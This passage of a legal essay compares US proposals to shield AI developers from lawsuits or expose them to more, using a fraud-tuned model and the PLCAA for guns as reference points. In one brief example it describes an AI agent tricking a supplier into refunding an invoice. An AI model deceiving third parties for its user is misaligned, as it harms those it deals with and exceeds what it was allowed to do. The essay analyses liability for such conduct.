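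Publishing model weights raises a different speech issue. In an earlier article, *Crime-Facilitating Speech* (2005), Volokh argued that information with both lawful and criminal uses should usually stay protected when published to the world. He would allow liability mainly where the speaker gives it to people he knows to be criminals, where it has almost no lawful use, or where the possible harm is extraordinary. An open-weight developer fits the protected category fairly well, but a firm coaching fraudsters in a private channel does not. Some courts have treated source code as speech, but weights are less like a book than source code is, because nobody can read them. In 2001 the Second Circuit accepted that code can be speech but still upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did.

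Section 230, the 1996 statute that protects websites from liability for other people's content, is a separate defense, discussed below with the AI bills.

### What a ruling would decide for a fraud-tuned model

A dismissal in favor of Canadian courts would leave the entrustment question open in the United States. A ruling on the merits would carry more weight, but Corley would be predicting California law, and other judges could disagree with her. As a trial judge, she can't refer the question to California's Supreme Court. The Ninth Circuit could on appeal, as the Second Circuit did with New York's highest court in *Hamilton*.

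If she allows the entrustment count to continue and treats ChatGPT as a chattel, the ruling would directly help a family whose relative died after a romance scam, because it would answer one of the main objections to suing a firm that hosts its model. The retired person, who suffered no physical harm, would have to persuade a court to apply the same reasoning to an ordinary negligence claim and then overcome the economic loss rule.

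The reasoning about a second supply would be useful there, because a seller that closes an account for fraud and then lets the same customer open another has created a dated record of what it knew. The record would matter most against careless sellers, since a seller that knowingly serves fraudsters has no reason to ban them. OpenAI's lawyers could fairly object that liability based on such records would encourage companies to review fewer accounts, but a screening duty like New York's would remove that incentive.

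A victory for OpenAI would be of limited help to the seller of a fraud-tuned model. Corley may decide that a general assistant is too remote from a shooting when it has an enormous number of lawful users and refused most of what one user wanted. A firm that trained its model on scam scripts could make few of the same arguments. Its model does not refuse, most of its subscribers may be criminals, and the messages it writes are the means of the fraud, with no separate weapon involved.

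The suits may have their greatest practical effect on developers that sell access to their models over the internet. If M.G.'s theory succeeds, a developer such as xAI, whose Grok model Simonovich found behind one version of WormGPT, could not safely assume that banning the seller ended its responsibility. It would also have to make some effort to recognize the seller if they registered again.

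## Bills to shield AI companies from suits or expose them to more

Legislators could act before Judge Corley or any other judge decides who may sue an AI company. Since 2025, members of Congress and of the Illinois legislature have proposed some bills that would protect developers from certain suits, as the PLCAA protects gun companies, and others that would give injured people new claims. None of the proposals compared here had become law by early December 2026. AI companies can already try to invoke an older immunity, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996.

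### Section 230 and a model's own words

Congress wrote Section 230 after a New York judge held the online service Prodigy responsible for a user's defamatory post. The section prevents courts from treating an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. It does not protect anyone responsible, "in whole or in part", for creating or developing the information. A newspaper's website is therefore immune from liability for readers' comments but not for its own articles.

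Unlike the PLCAA, Section 230 has no general exception for a company that knew of the danger. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), an anonymous user posted Kenneth Zeran's phone number in adverts for T-shirts that joked about the Oklahoma City bombing. Zeran received death threats and complained repeatedly to AOL, but the Fourth Circuit held the company immune.

Section 230 immunity has already defeated a gun suit that the PLCAA might have allowed. In 2012 Radcliffe Haughton, whom a court order barred from having a gun, bought one through Armslist, a website for gun adverts, and killed his wife and two other people. His stepdaughter sued Armslist, arguing that the site's design helped such buyers, partly by letting them search for private sellers, who did not have to run background checks. In *Daniel v. Armslist* (2019), Wisconsin's Supreme Court dismissed her claim because it depended on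 an advert that someone else had written. Armslist was immune even if it knew that prohibited buyers were using the site.

An entrustment claim might fail in the same way. In *Fields v. Twitter* (2016), a federal trial judge treated the decision about who may open an account as a publisher's decision. Under that reasoning, a model seller that qualified for Section 230 could keep serving a fraudster after a bank complained about him without being liable for negligent entrustment.

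Whether Section 230 protects a model seller depends on who provides the model's output. A company can argue that the model assembles other people's writing in answer to a user's request, much as a search engine summarizes web pages. The better argument is that nobody else wrote the sentence the model produced. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested as much at the 2023 argument in *Gonzalez v. Google*, and so have Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote the law. No federal appeals court appears to have decided the question. Character Technologies did not rely on Section 230 in *Garcia*. OpenAI listed it among its defenses in 2025, after the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself, sued over his conversations with ChatGPT.

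Courts often ask whether the service contributed materially to what made the content unlawful. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), the Ninth Circuit held that a housing website was not immune for a questionnaire that required users to state their sex, sexual orientation and whether they had children, but was immune for an open comment box. Training a model on scam scripts, as the hypothetical firm did, resembles writing the questionnaire. When a general assistant corrects the spelling in a message the fraudster wrote, its role is closer to that of the comment box, so a careless seller has an arguable defense for some messages.

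Two proposals would remove the doubt about whether Section 230 immunity covers generative AI. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill in 2023 to deny the immunity for claims about generative AI, but Congress did not pass it. The Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft that Senator Marsha Blackburn released in March 2026, would repeal Section 230 altogether after two years, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg's summary, *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026).

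### The RISE Act: immunity in return for disclosure

Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming introduced the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act on June 12, 2025. The U.S. Senate's *RISE Act of 2025* (2025) would make a developer immune from civil suits over an AI product's errors when a "learned professional", such as a doctor or lawyer, used the product to serve a client. If a model gave a doctor the wrong dose, the patient could sue the doctor for malpractice but could not sue the developer.

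The developer would have to qualify for this immunity before releasing the product. It would have to publish a model card, which describes the product's training data sources, test results, intended uses and limits, and the instructions that shape the product's behavior, including the system prompt and the guidance it gave to people who rated answers during training. It could withhold trade secrets only if they were unrelated to safety, and would have to justify each omission in writing. It would also have to give professionals clear documentation of known failures.

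A developer would have 30 days to update these documents after releasing a new version or discovering a serious new type of failure. If it missed the deadline, it would lose immunity for later harm that the delay caused. It would have no immunity for recklessness or willful misconduct, and the bill would leave state claims for fraud and knowing misrepresentation in place.

The retired person who lost $80,000 could sue the firm despite this bill, because the fraudster was not a licensed professional serving a client. The hardest case would be a crooked lawyer who used the model to cheat a client. The firm might then claim the shield, because the bill's definition of "error" includes deceptive output and its definition of "developer" covers the firm. But the firm would first have had to publish its scam instructions, and a seller that hides its product's purpose could not do that without exposing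 itself.

VentureBeat quoted Lummis's argument that the country should not "let labs write the rules in the shadows". The bill's findings give another reason, that uncertainty about liability slows the use of AI in professional work. The Senate referred the bill to the Commerce Committee, which does not appear to have voted on it. Its planned effective date, December 1, 2025, has passed, and it will lapse if it is not enacted before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

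### SB 3444: a shield for the largest harms

Illinois state senator Bill Cunningham filed SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, on February 4, 2026. The bill would protect only developers that trained a "frontier model", meaning one that took more than 10^26 computing operations or more than $100 million in computing to train. These developers would not be liable for "critical harms" unless they caused them intentionally or recklessly.

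A critical harm is the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage to property rights. It must result from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model acting with "no meaningful human intervention" in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. The shield would apply only to harms this large, so relatives could still sue a careless developer if its model had helped kill 99 people, but could not if it had helped kill 100.

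To qualify for immunity, a developer would publish a safety protocol and a report summarizing its risk assessments, and follow the protocol before releasing the model. The wording does not make immunity depend on following the protocol after release, so a developer could promise to monitor its model for dangerous use, then stop and keep its immunity, unless a court considered that reckless. It could skip publishing both documents if it foresaw no material difference in risk between the new model and one it had already evaluated. Signing up to the European Union's rules, or letting a federal agency study its models, would also help it qualify.

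The bill would do little for the hypothetical firm. A firm that tunes somebody else's model has probably not trained a frontier model, though it might argue that fine-tuning one counts. At $80,000 per victim, losses would reach $1 billion only after 12,500 people had been defrauded, and the bill does not say whether losses from separate frauds are added together. A human also ran the fraud against the retired person. Scam software that found and deceived victims by itself would fit the bill better, provided that stolen money counts as damage to property rights. Even then, the bill would probably benefit the developer of the base model.

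OpenAI supported the bill in April 2026. Munis (2026) reported in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground* the company's view that the approach reduced the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology. Anthropic called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card". Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, said that intent or recklessness is an unusual standard for highly dangerous activities, where a company's state of mind typically does not matter. Gabriel Weil, also a law professor, objected that a developer would get "near total protection" for meeting a very weak requirement.

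In May, OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate, "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444" (testimony reproduced in Miller 2026, *It's just a bill*). She said the company had backed the bill because it contributed to a coordinated approach to safety, and that some people had taken its silence on the safe harbor as an endorsement. That explanation is a little hard to accept, because the safe harbor was the main thing the bill offered developers.

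The Illinois General Assembly's official record, *SB3444* (2026), shows that the Senate sent the bill back to its Assignments Committee on May 22. The bill will expire with the current legislature in January 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed a stricter bill, SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July. It requires the largest developers to follow published safety frameworks and hire outside auditors. The new law gives injured people no right to sue, according to the Legal Examiner's *Illinois's New AI Law Won't Let You Sue Over AI Harm*.

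### The AI LEAD Act: a right to sue over lost money

Senators Dick Durbin of Illinois and Josh Hawley of Missouri introduced the AI LEAD Act on September 29, 2025. It would let individuals, states and the U.S. Attorney General bring product liability claims against AI companies in federal court. The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025) defines harm to include financial and reputational injury and emotional distress as well as physical injury, so the retired person's loss of $80,000 would qualify and the economic loss rule would no longer be an obstacle.

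The definitions also fit a claim against the firm. A "developer" is anyone who designs, produces, owns or substantially modifies an AI system, and "design" includes choosing training data and fine-tuning. The scam scripts would therefore be part of the design that the retired person was challenging.

A claimant could sue over careless design, poor warnings, a broken promise about the product, or a defect that made it unreasonably dangerous. The defect claim would not require carelessness, and it would cover products that became dangerous when someone "misused" them in a reasonably foreseeable way. By contrast, when someone fires a gun in a deliberate crime, the PLCAA treats the crime as the only cause of the harm in a defect claim.

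In a design claim, the retired person would normally have to prove that the developer could have adopted a reasonable alternative design. The firm would object that an ordinary assistant is a different product, not a safer version of the same one. The bill waives the alternative-design requirement if the design is "manifestly unreasonable", a concept from existing product law. The Restatement's example is a toy gun that fires pellets hard enough to injure children, which has little value and is considerably dangerous. A fraud-tuned model is a good candidate for this exception, although the firm would again point to banks that train their staff with scam messages.

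A careless seller of a well-designed general assistant is harder to sue under the bill because, unlike negligent marketing and negligent entrustment, the bill creates no claim for choosing customers carelessly. The retired person might argue that a hosted product with no way to detect fraud is badly designed. If that argument failed, state law would still apply wherever it didn't conflict with the federal act.

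The developer of the base model would face more risk than it does now. It would not be strictly liable for harm "solely caused" by someone else's substantial modification, but a modification counts as substantial only if the developer neither authorized nor reasonably anticipated it. Open-weight developers publish their models partly so that others can change them, and after WormGPT, a victim could argue that they should anticipate scam training as well. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), an organization that campaigns on AI risk, would similarly treat the developer as the manufacturer unless a third party "substantially and unforeseeably" alters the model.

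Under the bill, a "deployer", meaning anyone who uses the system or operates it for others, could also be liable in place of a developer that is insolvent or outside a court's jurisdiction. An American reseller of a foreign fraud tool could then owe what the tool's maker would have owed. Foreign developers would have to name an agent in the United States to receive lawsuits, but a seller as secretive as WormGPT's would be very unlikely to do so.

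Under this clause, if a developer has not specified an intended use, courts would infer one from its target market and how it distributes the product. The evidence would resemble the forums and private channels described earlier, but the clause helps only to decide whether a deployer misused the product. A firm that advertises a "helpful assistant for everyone" has arguably already specified a use.

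The bill would apply to suits filed after it became law, even if the harm came earlier. The National Law Review says this could raise fairness and due process concerns. That objection has some merit for developers who met the standards of their day, but much less for a firm that knowingly helped a fraud, because doing so was already unlawful.

The bill was still in the Senate Judiciary Committee in mid-2026, according to PolicySoup's bill-tracking page *AI LEAD Act*, and does not appear to have moved since. Durbin is retiring, so another senator would have to join Hawley in reviving it next year. Blackburn's draft would impose much the same liability on developers, according to Barnes & Thornburg. Some state legislators have adopted the idea too. The day after Cunningham filed SB 3444, Illinois state senator Mary Edly-Allen introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Product Liability Act* (2026),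 which would make developers liable for defective designs and inadequate warnings.

### The SAFE AI Act draft

Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, released an outline of the SAFE AI Act on November 19, 2026, and a discussion draft followed within about two weeks. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, call the act the strongest of three federal proposals on the most advanced models. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the Commerce Secretary block a model that seems unacceptably dangerous.

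The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, such as an AI agent tricking a supplier into refunding an invoice to save its user money. In the retired person's case, the model did what the firm had trained it to do and what the subscriber wanted, so the clause probably would not cover the firm. The clause also does not appear to require sellers to check their customers.

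*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes the proposal as "a floor – not a ceiling", so states could adopt stronger rules, perhaps including a screening duty like New York's for guns. Most of the draft's measures would take effect 18 months after it became law. Its sponsors had not introduced it by early December and will probably have to do so in the next Congress.

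The CLAIM Act is another draft with a similar aim. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reported in October that Representative Lori Trahan wanted to make it easier for third parties to sue developers whose AI agents cause harm. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes the draft as a way for people harmed by AI systems to seek damages. How much it would help the victim of a human fraudster depends on whether its final text covers misuse as well as an agent's own conduct.

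### The proposals beside the PLCAA

| Law or proposal | Who is protected or exposed | Which harms | Main condition | What ends protection | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLCAA | Protects licensed gun makers and dealers, ammunition sellers and trade associations | Harm from criminal misuse of a gun or ammunition | A federal license for makers and gun dealers | Six exceptions, including negligent entrustment and knowing breaches of laws on gun sales | In force since 2005 |
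| Section 230 | Protects online services | Harm from content that others provide | None | Helping to create the content; federal criminal law still applies | In force since 1996 |
| RISE Act | Protects AI developers | Errors when professionals serve clients | Publishing instructions, test results and known limits | Recklessness, willful misconduct or fraud | No committee vote found |
| SB 3444 | Protects developers of the largest models | 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | Publishing a safety protocol and report | Intent or recklessness | Back in the Assignments Committee since May |
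| AI LEAD Act | Exposes developers and some deployers | Physical, financial, reputational and emotional harm | The claimant proves a defect, carelessness or a broken warranty | Gives no immunity | In the Judiciary Committee at last report |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Exposes developers of advanced models | Models' unintended actions against third parties | The developer did not intend the action | Gives no immunity | Discussion draft |

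The PLCAA covers products that can kill, and it is the only immunity in the table that requires a government license. It is also the closest to the problem of fraud-tuned models because it mainly protects sellers when customers deliberately commit crimes, while the RISE Act deals with mistakes and SB 3444 with catastrophes.

### What a PLCAA for language models would do

If Congress copied the PLCAA and replaced guns with language models, the new act would bar suits against model makers and sellers over harm from a customer's crime, including fraud. Whether a particular defendant could still be sued would depend on the act's exceptions.

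The entrustment exception would not help the retired person, because the PLCAA's definition requires a risk of physical injury. Congress could add financial loss to the definition. The exception might then reach a careless seller with thousands of scam conversations on its servers, since it covers a seller who "reasonably should know" that the customer is dangerous. A seller that kept no logs and asked customers no questions would be safer from suit than one that did both.

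A PLCAA copied word for word for AI models would protect careless sellers almost completely. The exception for breaking a safety law would rarely apply, because no American statute requires model sellers to check their customers. The predicate exception requires a knowing violation, which a careless seller has not committed. The sole-cause clause would defeat claims over defects.

A knowing seller would be more exposed. The retired person could sue under the predicate exception if a court held that a consumer protection or fraud statute was "applicable to the sale or marketing" of models, as Connecticut's Supreme Court held for guns in *Soto*. If the seller had already been convicted of supplying a tool it knew a customer would use for crime, the exception for convicted suppliers might also apply. Without a conviction, the dispute over whether the statute was "applicable" could take years.

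The developer of the base model would gain the most certainty. *Hamilton* and *Soto* already make a negligence or entrustment claim against it difficult, and immunity would let it end such suits earlier. But the new act could also protect a developer that kept supplying an account after a researcher had shown that the account was being used to run a fraud service. Today the retired person could at least argue that continuing to supply the account was negligent.

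Congress could avoid some of these results by giving immunity only to sellers that reasonably screen their customers. If the statute also excluded models tuned or advertised for deception, the seller of a fraud-tuned model could not qualify merely by filling in forms.

### The case for immunity

The best argument for protecting AI developers is that they don't collect all the benefits of their products. Ramakrishnan defends negligence over strict liability partly because negligence takes more account of an activity's value to people other than the company. Suppose a developer earns $10 million from a writing feature, its customers gain a further $90 million in saved time, and fraudsters use the feature to steal $20 million. Society gains $80 million overall, but a developer that had to pay for every theft would lose $10 million and withdraw the feature.

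The numbers are very different for a fraud-tuned model. If the firm earns $1 million, its few honest customers gain another $1 million and victims lose $20 million, then making the firm pay for the victims' losses would shut down a service that does far more harm than good. Supporters of immunity for general assistants can therefore accept liability for fraud-tuned models without contradicting themselves.

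The example is also a stronger argument against strict liability than against lawsuits in general. Under negligence, the first developer owes nothing if it took reasonable precautions. Supporters of immunity therefore have to show that courts would apply negligence badly, or that defending the claims would itself be ruinous. They have some grounds for concern, because nobody knows yet how much care a jury would expect, a jury may find a fraud more foreseeable after it has happened, and one model serves so many people that a single mistake could lead to thousands of suits.

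Differences among state laws add to the uncertainty. *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, an article by the law firm Leake & Andersson, counts about 100 AI measures that 38 states enacted in 2025. A large company can follow them all, but a volunteer group that publishes open-weight models may prefer to stop publishing. This is a reason for one clear national standard, though that standard could as easily impose a duty as grant immunity.

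Another advantage of conditional immunity is that it could encourage developers to disclose risks. Ramakrishnan warns that the threat of suits discourages them from investigating and disclosing new ones. An internal study showing that a model is good at romance scams could become a plaintiff's best evidence that the developer knew of the risk. Under the RISE Act, a developer would keep its immunity if it published such a finding and could lose that immunity if it hid the finding.

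### The case against immunity

Opponents answer that companies take more care when they expect to pay for harm. In a press release from Sen. Josh Hawley's office, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, Durbin argued that letting victims sue would force AI companies to develop their products "with safety in mind". Discussing California's SB 1047, LawAI, a group that researches AI law, wanted developers to ask what would make their systems safe rather than which requirements they had to meet to satisfy the state's attorney general.

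Checklists are a particular problem where the danger changes quickly. A developer could publish its SB 3444 protocol in February and learn in June that criminals had found a way around its safeguards. Ordinary negligence law would then require it to respond reasonably. Under the bill, it would be liable for a critical harm only if its failure to respond was reckless. The shield would not apply to frauds below the $1 billion threshold, so ordinary law would still give developers a reason to take care.

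The incentive argument is weaker for sellers that courts cannot reach. WormGPT's first seller worked under a false name from Portugal, and many of his successors are still anonymous, so neither immunity nor liability would change their behavior much. The rules matter more to sellers with a registered company and a bank account, and to the firms that sellers depend on, including developers that host models.

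The strongest objection to copying the PLCAA is that AI sellers face nothing like the licensing and buyer checks that still apply to gun sellers despite their immunity. If Congress protected model sellers now, neither regulators nor victims would have an effective way to act against a merely careless seller. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, a bill that Hashim and colleagues describe, would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. That might justify some protection for approved developers, but it would not control the small firms that adapt models for fraud.

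The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, treats liability for severe harms, without a blanket safe harbor, as the backstop for a developer's other duties. Ramakrishnan agrees that liability alone is not enough and thinks a strong system of advance regulation is urgently needed. In the meantime, he would strengthen negligence law by having courts recognize a duty of care where a model causes financial or emotional harm by behaving much as a human wrongdoer would. This would help the retired person get past the economic loss rule, because a model that lies to someone for money behaves like a con artist. He would also let a jury infer carelessness from such behavior. A plaintiff suing over a fraud-tuned model would hardly need that inference, since the maker's own training choices are the evidence.

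Congress addressed the nuclear industry's fear of ruinous claims with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which limits the industry's total liability for an accident but requires licensed reactor operators to carry insurance and contribute to a shared fund for victims. Neither the RISE Act nor SB 3444 would create such a fund. Under the RISE Act, a client could still sue a professional who had relied on a faulty model. Victims of a disaster covered by SB 3444 might be able to sue only the person who had used the model to cause it, and if the model had acted alone, they might have no one to sue.
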